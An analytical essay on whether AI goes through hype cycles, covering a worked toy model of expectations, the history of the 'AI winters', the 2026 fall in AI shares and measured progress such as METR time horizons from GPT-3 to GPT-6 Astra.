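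A close fit to past data would not show that the model's explanation is right either. Hashemi and colleagues point out that their three adjustable quantities, $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $T$, can reproduce the three features other researchers use to describe a hype pattern: the strength of the enthusiasm, the depth of the fall and the overall length. With as many adjustable quantities as features, the model could fit a wide range of histories, including ones with different causes. A better test would be to measure $T$ separately, perhaps by recording how long reviewers take to find serious faults in new products, and then use it to predict the depth of the fall.

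One simple simulation of individual behaviour is enough to refute the argument that expectations of a technology could fall only because progress had stopped, provided that expectations in the simulation fall while the technology improves. Critics have long dismissed such simulations as "toy models" because they simplify people so much and rarely use real data. That is a fair objection to using one to forecast when interest in AI will recover, but a weaker one to using it as a counterexample.

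### A worked example

The counterexample needs only one equation. Suppose that a new system raises the capability of a technology from 10 to 40 on some scale, and that capability then improves by 3 points a year. In year $t$ it is

$$C(t) = 40 + 3t.$$

Let $E(t)$ be the level of capability that people expect, on the same scale. Before the launch they correctly expected 10, so $E(0)=E(-1)=10$. Each year they revise their expectation as follows:

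$$E(t+1) = E(t) + 0.5\,[C(t)-E(t)] + 0.8\,[E(t)-E(t-1)].$$

The first term is what people expect now. The second is a correction that closes half the gap between that expectation and what the technology does. The third is momentum, which adds 80% of the latest change in expectations. It represents everything that makes rising enthusiasm lead to more enthusiasm, such as repeated news stories and rising share prices. After a fall, the same term pushes expectations down further. The numbers 0.5 and 0.8 are made up for illustration.

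The last column of the table gives the expectation when the momentum term is removed.

| Year | Capability | Expectation | Expectation without momentum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 43 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 46 | 46.0 | 34.0 |
| 3 | 49 | 62.8 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 52 | 69.3 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 55 | 65.9 | 48.3 |
| 6 | 58 | 57.7 | 51.6 |
| 7 | 61 | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 51.0 | 57.9 |
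| 9 | 67 | 57.3 | 61.0 |
| 10 | 70 | 67.2 | 64.0 |
| 11 | 73 | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| 12 | 76 | 82.2 | 70.0 |

In year 2, expectations exactly match what the technology can do. But they have just risen by 21 points, and momentum adds another 16.8 the following year. They peak at about 69 in year 4, when capability is only 52. The correction then outweighs the momentum, and expectations start to fall. By year 6 they almost exactly match capability again, but the momentum is now downward, and they keep falling until they reach about 51 in year 8, when capability is 64. From year 4 to year 8, expectations fall by 18 points while the technology improves by 12.

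Without momentum there is no overshoot. Let $G(t)=C(t)-E(t)$ be the amount by which people underestimate the technology. Each year they close half the gap and the technology moves 3 points further ahead, so

$$G(t+1) = 0.5\,G(t) + 3.$$

The gap shrinks from 30 towards 6, so expectations never exceed capability. Expectations also never fall, because people always have some of the gap left to close. With momentum of 0.4 instead of 0.8, expectations exceed capability by less than a point, in year 4, and still rise every year.

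But when a technology improves steadily, assuming that recent changes will continue works better in the long run than reacting only to what the technology can already do. Without this momentum, people end up permanently 6 points behind, which is two years of progress. With momentum at 0.8, the swings gradually die away and leave people only 1.2 points behind. This may be one reason people keep extrapolating even though it misleads them badly after a sudden jump.

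Now suppose the technology makes the same initial jump to 40 but never improves again, and momentum is a little weaker, at 0.65. Expectations peak at about 53 in year 4 and again fall by 18 points over the same four years, to about 35 in year 8. They then recover to about 42 in year 12, because people had become too pessimistic about a technology that was no longer improving. This is one way expectations can recover without any technical progress, as they do in Akiyama, Long and Yoshida's model.

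An observer in year 8 who had only the shape of the two opinion curves would have trouble telling which technology was improving, because the peaks and troughs come in the same years and the falls are the same size. The curves separate later, when expectations of the improving technology pass their old peak in year 11 and those of the stalled one settle near 40, but that is too late for a funder who has to decide in year 8 whether to renew a grant. Testing the technologies themselves would have shown the difference by year 8, since one would have improved from 52 to 64 since expectations peaked and the other would still have scored 40.

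## Whether AI has had booms and winters

In the usual history of AI, excessive enthusiasm has twice led to an "AI winter", a fall in both funding and interest. Researchers promised thinking machines in the 1950s and 1960s, failed to build them, and lost their funding in the first winter, from about 1974 to 1980. A boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, followed in the 1980s and ended in a second winter. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) still gives this account. The evidence is much better for the second winter than for the first.

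### Early promises and their critics

The early promises were extravagant. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do every human job in organisations in "much less than 25 years", and would match the brain's problem-solving ability within ten. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes these predictions in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. He adds that people also made over-optimistic forecasts about computer graphics and databases in those years, but that these technologies eventually surpassed the forecasts, while Simon's methods never came close to fulfilling his.

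Simon had some evidence, since he and Allen Newell had written a program that proved theorems in logic. But such programs worked by searching through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows very fast as steps are added. Suppose each step offers ten choices and a computer can check a million sequences a second. It can check all the six-step sequences in one second, but checking all the twelve-step ones would take about twelve days. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion, and because of it, success on small problems was weak evidence of success on large ones.

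Machine translation was the first branch of AI to lose its funding. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM made headlines with a public demonstration of a machine that had a vocabulary of 250 words and translated only 49 selected Russian sentences. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. That gave the sponsors good reason to stop paying for it, and American funding all but ended. The slump was limited to this branch of AI, and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded AI generously at MIT and Stanford throughout the 1960s.

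The fall in British funding is harder to interpret. In 1972 the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI. He spent about two months on the survey, and the council published it with comments from four other researchers in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). Lighthill thought that work on advanced automation and on computer models of the nervous system had made respectable progress, though often less than expected. He was much more critical of research meant to connect the two, mainly building general-purpose robots, and doubted that there was a good case for it.

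He did praise SHRDLU, a program that discussed toy blocks in English, but warned against generalising from one success. That warning was sound. Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, later said that he had carefully scripted its famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM.

By the usual account, the British government then ended support for AI research at most universities. Jim Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) describes a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted a decade. Howe led Edinburgh's AI department from 1977 to 1996. It had only four academic staff when Alvey, a new government computing programme, began in 1983, and Alvey's money soon helped raise that to 15. Between the cuts and Alvey, the department still developed a version of the programming language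 Prolog that strongly influenced Japan's national computing project, and started teaching undergraduates.

Disappointment with AI was only one cause of the British cuts. Edinburgh's senior researchers were quarrelling so badly that the council had heard about it, and Howe says this is why it called in Lighthill. They were also pressing for an expensive American computer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's concerns about costs. Agar (2020) shows in *What is science for?* that the council steered Lighthill's supposedly independent survey at the outset, and argues that Lighthill's criticisms followed from his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Haigh goes further and says the council commissioned the survey to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's Edinburgh laboratory. If Haigh is right, the council already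 wanted the cut and AI's broken promises helped to justify it.

### Growth in the 1970s

Alan Bundy, who joined Edinburgh in 1971, says in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the abstract of a talk, that the report drastically reduced funding for AI across the world. Howe thinks that confidence in AI also fell in the United States, but less than in Britain. Haigh doubts that an attack on one controversial British laboratory could have had so wide an effect, and argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s.

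Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's survey came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, supposedly the depth of the winter, it had 3,500. It grew by about 19% a year before 1973 and about 23% a year after. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Haigh also searched Google's database of digitised books and found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. Its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, he added that conference attendance grew and the field spread internationally.

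This is good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but weaker evidence that AI was doing especially well, because computer science was growing quickly too. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science around 1971 and 15,121 a decade later, growth of about 20% a year. Compared with that, SIGART's growth looks fairly ordinary, though it looks remarkable next to the ACM's. The word counts also include criticism, and several books attacking AI's promises appeared in these years.

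More importantly, neither measure tracks funding. Joining an interest group costs very little compared with running a laboratory, and a student who joins one may never receive a research grant. Membership and funding could easily have moved in opposite directions because the money was so concentrated. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or fixed deliverables. As a hypothetical example, suppose three laboratories had 80% of the field's money and a tenth of its researchers. If their funding halved while everyone else's doubled, total funding would fall by a fifth, but nine in ten researchers would work somewhere with twice as much money.

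The memory of a winter may be so strong because the people who lost easy money worked at the most famous laboratories, and they and their students gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Haigh accepts that they may well have suffered, but points out that Congress, worried about military influence over universities, had by 1973 barred the agency from funding research without direct military relevance. That would have hurt AI whatever anyone thought of its progress. Attitudes toward AI probably mattered as well. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, recalled that his colleagues had promised the agency more in each proposal because they couldn't promise less than last time, and that some of the agency's staff wanted to teach them a lesson. In 1974 the agency cancelled a speech-recognition contract worth $3 million a year because it felt misled about what it would get.

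AI funding probably fell in Britain and at a few American laboratories in the 1970s, but the field as a whole clearly grew. No one has yet added up grants across enough countries and universities to show whether total funding fell. Until someone does, "the first AI winter" is a poor name for the period, since the term implies that both the field and its funding shrank.

### The expert-systems bust

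Haigh does accept the second winter, and the evidence for it is much broader. The boom before it came from expert systems. Engineers built these by interviewing specialists, turning their knowledge into if-then rules, testing the rules on real cases and going back to the specialists about the mistakes. The best-known example, XCON, started with 480 rules and configured the computers that customers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC put the annual savings from XCON and a sister system at over $40 million. Senator cites estimates that about $1 billion was invested in AI in 1985.

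Governments joined in, partly because they feared Japan, which had announced an ambitious "Fifth Generation" computing project. In the United States, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three AI companies, campaigned for massive public investment to stay ahead. In 1983, Congress funded the Strategic Computing Initiative at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which was supposed to produce self-driving military vehicles, among other things.

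At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale warned of a worst case, which he called unlikely, in which within five years DARPA's vehicles and the Japanese project failed, every start-up closed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects to get funding. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade this was happening "just as described". That is slightly too strong, since Senator notes that Carnegie Group, a leading start-up, survived until another company bought it in 1998. But DARPA did abandon its vehicle at the end of 1987, and sales of expert-system products slumped.

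Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Grants became harder to get. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in books as at its peak. These independent measures fell together, unlike in the 1970s. But the winter may have been mainly American and British, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

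Much of the disillusionment was deserved. Companies bought expert systems to save on scarce experts, then had to hire new ones to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. The systems couldn't learn and gave unreliable answers in cases their rules didn't cover. Senator adds that even a system that solved medical diagnosis would not have helped doctors much, because diagnosis is a small part of their job. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as a bold idea, went through university and company laboratories, and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time. Databases became standard in almost every large company and made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses. A technology can apparently survive a period of bold claims if customers find that it saves more than it costs.

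People were wrong to apply the verdict on expert systems to AI as a whole. Speech recognition, the clearest example, kept improving through the worst of the winter. By 1984 researchers at IBM had a system that reliably transcribed words from a vocabulary of five thousand, though a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence. It used statistics from large amounts of text instead of hand-written rules. By the end of the 1990s, similar methods were transcribing continuous speech on home computers. IBM also applied them to machine translation in the late 1980s, with great success, about twenty years after the ALPAC report.

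Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections, also improved. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a practical way of training networks with several layers. Bell Labs used such networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines used them. Judea Pearl's 1988 book set out his method for reasoning with uncertain evidence. So capability improved for more than a decade while interest in "AI" fell, much as in the invented example of momentum and overshoot.

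The comparison is imperfect because hardly anyone called this work AI. IBM did not use the term for its speech research, and many neural-network researchers preferred "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". Even rule-based software continued under the name "business logic". Part of the apparent winter was therefore a change of vocabulary, as McDermott had predicted. Anyone counting uses of "artificial intelligence" would have missed the most important progress in the field.

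The slump may still have slowed that progress. Neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s and might have advanced sooner with more grants. But they also needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1990, and it is hard to say which shortage mattered more.

Whether AI went through a full cycle is also debatable. Attendance and investment recovered, but expert systems came back only as a feature of other software. The recovery came from methods that the leading AI textbooks of the 1980s had left out or dismissed. In the 2023 lecture *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh compares AI to a commercial brand that outlives the products first sold under it. On that view, the brand completed a cycle without the technology that caused the boom.

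### The boom since 2022 and the fall in AI shares

The current boom grew out of neural networks and sped up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Senator counted papers that mentioned language models in their titles at a leading AI conference and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024. That is roughly 250 times the estimate for 1985, or more than 80 times after adjusting for inflation, though the two figures probably don't cover exactly the same things.

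AI's funding also comes from different sources now. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, describes twentieth-century AI as mostly academic, government-funded and rarely used outside the laboratory, and today's as mostly commercial, investor-funded and widely used. A few officials could once cause a slump by changing their minds. Shareholders and lenders can now do the same, and many of them became nervous in autumn 2026.

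On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, November 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, December 2026). Stringham's *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026), a consultant's opinion piece, cites Bank of America's November survey of fund managers. The share of managers who said that companies were investing too much in AI exceeded the share who said the opposite by a record 38 percentage points. In the same survey, 52% expected at least one of the biggest AI infrastructure providers to announce a spending cut within six months.

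The systems did not get worse in those months. On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's two newest models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which an earlier model had never managed. In October OpenAI had released a computer-checked proof that settled half of one of the most famous open problems in mathematical physics. Computing power was also still growing. According to Xinhua, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, twice as much as a year earlier. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that new capacity has grown at that rate since 2024. But its data stop in mid-2026, and Nvidia was largely delivering chips ordered before shares fell. If investors' doubts do slow the growth of computing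 power, the effect will come later.

Investors can lose faith in the returns on AI without changing their minds about what it can do. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. None of these is a claim that the models have stopped improving. A standard formula for the value of a company whose profits grow steadily shows how much such worries can matter:

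$$V = \frac{D}{r-g}.$$

Here $D$ is next year's payout to shareholders, $g$ is the rate at which payouts grow, and $r$ is the annual return that investors demand. Suppose $g$ is 5% and $r$ is 8%. If investors become more worried about debt and demand 9%, the value falls by a quarter, about as much as the chip index did, even though investors expect the same profits as before. If they still demand 8% but cut their growth forecast to 4%, the value also falls by a quarter. The share price alone can't show which of these happened.

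A forecaster can expect lower profits from AI without thinking less of the technology. If better models let a data centre complete twice as many tasks a year, but competition cuts the price of each task by two thirds, the centre's revenue falls by a third. The investors who paid for the building lose out, even though its customers benefit from the better models.

Doubts about returns and capability overlap, since an investor who thought AI could soon do most office work would probably expect someone to make money from it. Some businesses also complain that AI applications are unreliable, which is partly a complaint about capability. But the fund managers' answers mainly concern spending, and Stringham, who advises companies on using AI and so has an interest in its reputation, reads them as a sign that investors are separating spending from results. Some AI companies could also still raise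 money. Two weeks after the Nasdaq's fall, Anthropic, a leading AI company, raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported.

Senator suggests that a boom can end in disillusionment, as with expert systems, in a gradual return to realistic expectations, or in what he calls "explosion", when the technology transforms the world as promised. He puts the internet in this last group despite the dotcom crash. Shares can therefore fall, even much further than they did in 2026, and the technology can still go on to justify most of the excitement.

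### How much a few episodes can show

On a generous count, AI has had three slumps: machine translation after 1966, Britain and the elite American laboratories in the 1970s, and most of the field after 1987. All three ended in some kind of recovery, but three cases are too few to show that AI always recovers. If each slump independently had a probability $p$ of ending in recovery, the chance of three recoveries would be $p^3$. This is above 5% for any $p$ above about 0.37, so at the usual 5% significance level the record is compatible with most AI slumps being permanent. If only the slump after 1987 counts, the same test rules out only values of $p$ below 0.05.

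Even this calculation overstates the optimists' case because of survivorship bias. If the field had disappeared in 1990, historians would not be studying its booms and busts. The three slumps were also not really independent, since they involved many of the same institutions and methods.

The record is no better for predicting when a recovery will come. British AI recovered after about ten years, with Alvey, while conference attendance took about 25 years to return to its 1986 level. That range is of little use to a foundation planning grants for the next five years. Pessimists have trouble forecasting too. In early 2025 Haigh, who knew the history of failed promises well, argued that ChatGPT was only faking its reasoning, after it gave bad advice on all six of his altered versions of a well-known probability puzzle. He was right about those answers, but they were a poor guide to what AI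 systems would be able to do by the end of 2026.

The years after 1987 show that funding and interest can fall while progress continues, and that people can be right to abandon a product but wrong to write off the field around it. The sample is too small to show how often either happens, so we can't use it to tell whether the fall in AI shares in 2026 is the start of a third winter. A third winter would also require research funding and interest to fall and stay down for years, as conference attendance did after 1986.

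## Measured AI progress during the disappointments of 2024 and 2025

Investors' doubts in 2026 were mostly about the returns on AI, but two earlier disappointments were about the technology itself. In late 2024, reports spread that making models larger no longer made them much better. In August 2025, much of the press took OpenAI's GPT-5 as a sign that progress was slowing. We can check both claims against the test results available at the time and the performance of the next models.

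### The scaling wall of late 2024

Until 2024, companies improved language models mainly by scaling up pre-training, which means training larger networks on more text with more computing power. In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and had long championed scaling, told Reuters that the gains from pre-training had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by posting that "there is no wall".

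The reports were largely right about pre-training. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It cost far more to run than the company's main model, GPT-4o, and was only modestly better at most tasks. Within two months, OpenAI announced that it would stop offering the model to developers.

But many people interpreted problems with one method as problems with AI in general, and OpenAI already had another method. In September 2024 it had released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which it trained partly by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A reasoning model also works through a problem at length before it answers, so it can use more computing power on harder questions.

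OpenAI announced a successor, o3, in December 2024, a month after the reports of a wall. It raised the best scores on some of the hardest maths, programming and science tests by more than ten percentage points, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. OpenAI reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard original problems from Epoch AI, on which no earlier model had passed 2%. This score was open to doubt because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it the following April. That was still five times the previous best, so the wall in pre-training had not stopped progress overall.

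### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI raised high expectations for GPT-5. Altman said the model had scared him and compared it to having an expert with a PhD on any topic. The evening before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the space station that destroys planets in *Star Wars*. The name also raised expectations. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* points out that OpenAI had led people to associate each new number with a much bigger model and a large jump in ability. It describes GPT-5 as a refinement that would once have had a name like "4.5".

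The launch of GPT-5 went badly. GPT-5 was several models, with a "router" that chose which one answered each question. The router broke on the first day, so many people got answers from a weaker model without knowing it. OpenAI also removed its older models without warning, set tight limits on use and gave GPT-5 a manner that many customers disliked. One chart in the launch presentation had a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%. Altman admitted the company had "totally screwed up some things", and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o and the menu for choosing a model.

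Within weeks of GPT-5's launch, New Scientist wrote that "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". The New Yorker asked "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, as saying it made sense for people to focus on applications, but left out the next part, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. It updated the article after he complained. Some officials in Washington took the launch as a sign that fears about AI had been exaggerated.

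New Scientist based its verdict on test scores. Its reporter, Alex Wilkins, had written that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, Wilkins named two and said that models released years apart are hard to compare. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 scored only a few points higher. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%.

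These figures can't support the conclusion, because a model that starts at 86% has no room to gain another 42 points. The share of failures that each model eliminated is a fairer comparison. On HumanEval, GPT-4 eliminated two thirds of GPT-3's failures, and GPT-5 eliminated four fifths of those that remained.

Tests with more room for improvement showed a much larger difference. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from public software projects, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of difficult maths problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, while OpenAI reported nearly 97% for the most powerful version of GPT-5.

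### How time horizons work

The best-known way to compare models released years apart is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, times them, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, with the same instructions and no help. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. Almost all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

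METR then fits a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task. If $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when $p$ is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes.

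GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The curve determined by these two points gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and a model usually finishes the ones it can do several times faster. It also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

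### GPT-5 and the year after it

GPT-5 fit METR's existing trend. Obsolete gives time horizons of nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which Obsolete reads as a relative slowdown, but the second increase also took less time. The doubling time fell from about 6.7 months (5.1 doublings in 34 months) to about 6.1 months (4.8 doublings in 29 months), so by this measure progress had sped up slightly.

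The pace also rose through both disappointments. Two weeks after the launch, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) later introduced a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, to about three and a half hours, and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. These revisions made the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look larger than it had in August 2025.

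One model's result could not have ruled out a recent slowdown. METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. With that much uncertainty, a model that had barely improved on its rivals from the month before could appear to be on trend. Comparisons between models are more precise than such ranges suggest, because the models attempt the same tasks, but a cautious observer would still have waited for more results. The evidence in August 2025 favoured continued progress without proving it, and the press had no good evidence of a slowdown.

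Results from the next few models settled the question. The table combines figures from Obsolete, *tdko's Shortform* and METR with figures from two later accounts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) provides the last row. The set of tasks changed over the period, so small differences between rows mean little.

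| Release | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---:|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 5 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

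The range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end was above GPT-5's revised horizon of three and a half hours, so by February 2026 it was very hard to argue that progress had stopped at GPT-5. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model at the end of the year would reach about 24 hours, but by early March she thought that was much too low.

METR's latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which adds much longer tasks. Faisal reports that it puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The figures in the table roughly agree. In the 13 months between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best models went from three and a half hours to a 40-hour week, which is 3.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. At the older rate of one every seven months, they would have reached only about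 13 hours.

AI improved even more visibly at mathematics. FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, a month before GPT-5, the best model scored about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), from the Chinese technology site QbitAI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which the newsletter Latent Space also reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had revised the problems in between, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the revision could hardly explain a difference of more than 90 points.

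Progress may also have accelerated because AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this effect at the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate as progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That earlier period includes both the supposed wall and the GPT-5 launch. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate still led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to shorten their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

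### Objections to the measure

Much of this argument depends on time horizons, which have serious weaknesses. METR itself found one in the week after the GPT-5 launch. Transformer reported that AI agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. Automatic scoring counts such code as a success. A later METR study also found that human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

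Unlike most work, the tasks also come with full instructions and a clear definition of success. METR times people who are new to the project, and an employee who already knows the software might need much less time. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's daily work.

Estimates of how long people take to do the tasks are uncertain too. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. In the new, longer set of tasks, most of the times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis under various assumptions about these times. It found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Doubling every horizon, for example, would not change the slope of the trend. The paper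 could not test whether METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, which could change the slope.

Small choices in the analysis affect the estimates more as models approach the limit of the tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected an analysis error, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. By May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so it needed longer tasks.

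*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more damaging objection by comparing extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the models' horizons on this work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolated estimates were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Naam, an author and investor, also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations predicted.

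The first finding is a strong reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can do a week of someone's job. The second is more relevant here because it concerns the pace of progress, but it covers only four months. People also tend to give harder work to a better assistant. If OpenAI's staff do this, the success rate on their tasks will understate how much the models have improved. A longer record of the same kind, with a fixed set of tasks, would be very informative.

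A statistical problem particularly affects the earlier period. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult METR's tasks are for AI systems and compares this with how long the tasks take people. Difficulty rises steadily with task length, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30, but it takes a large improvement to achieve the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours.

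GPT-4 was near the start of this flat stretch in 2023, and o3 was well beyond it by April 2025. The trend therefore probably exaggerates how much models improved in between, including at the time of the scaling-wall reports. o3's results on other tests are better evidence for that period. The factor of 27 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 also overstates the improvement. The gains since GPT-5 aren't exaggerated in this way, because they all came above 30 minutes.

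### Why people misread the pace

One reason is that companies now release models much more often. Suppose that ability doubles every six months. If a company releases a model every $m$ months, each release is better than the previous one by a factor of

$$2^{m/6}.$$

Suppose two companies each make their models 16 times as capable over two years. The first releases one new model at the end of that period, and the second releases one every three months. Each of the second company's eight releases is only about 1.4 times as capable as the last, since $(\sqrt{2})^8 = 16$. Its customers may never notice a breakthrough like the one the first company's customers see.

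Frequent releases also make it easier to mistake steady progress for a setback. Suppose a model 20% better than the trend is followed a quarter later by one 20% worse than the trend. The quarterly improvement factor would drop from 1.41 to $1.41 \times 0.8/1.2 = 0.94$, so the new model would actually be worse than the old one. If the two releases were two years apart, the same deviations would still leave a gain of almost 11 times.

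How large GPT-5's improvement looked depended on which model it was compared with. Its time horizon was 27 times GPT-4's, 1.5 times that of o3, which was less than four months old, and 1.25 times that of Grok 4, a competitor's model from the month before. If horizons double every seven months, a model should have a horizon about 1.5 times that of one four months older, so GPT-5's gain over o3 matched the trend. Obsolete argues that people compared GPT-5 with its newest competitors but remembered GPT-4 as an improvement on much older technology. ChatGPT had launched with a model based on work that was nearly a year old, which made GPT-4 seem even more dramatic when it came out a few months later.

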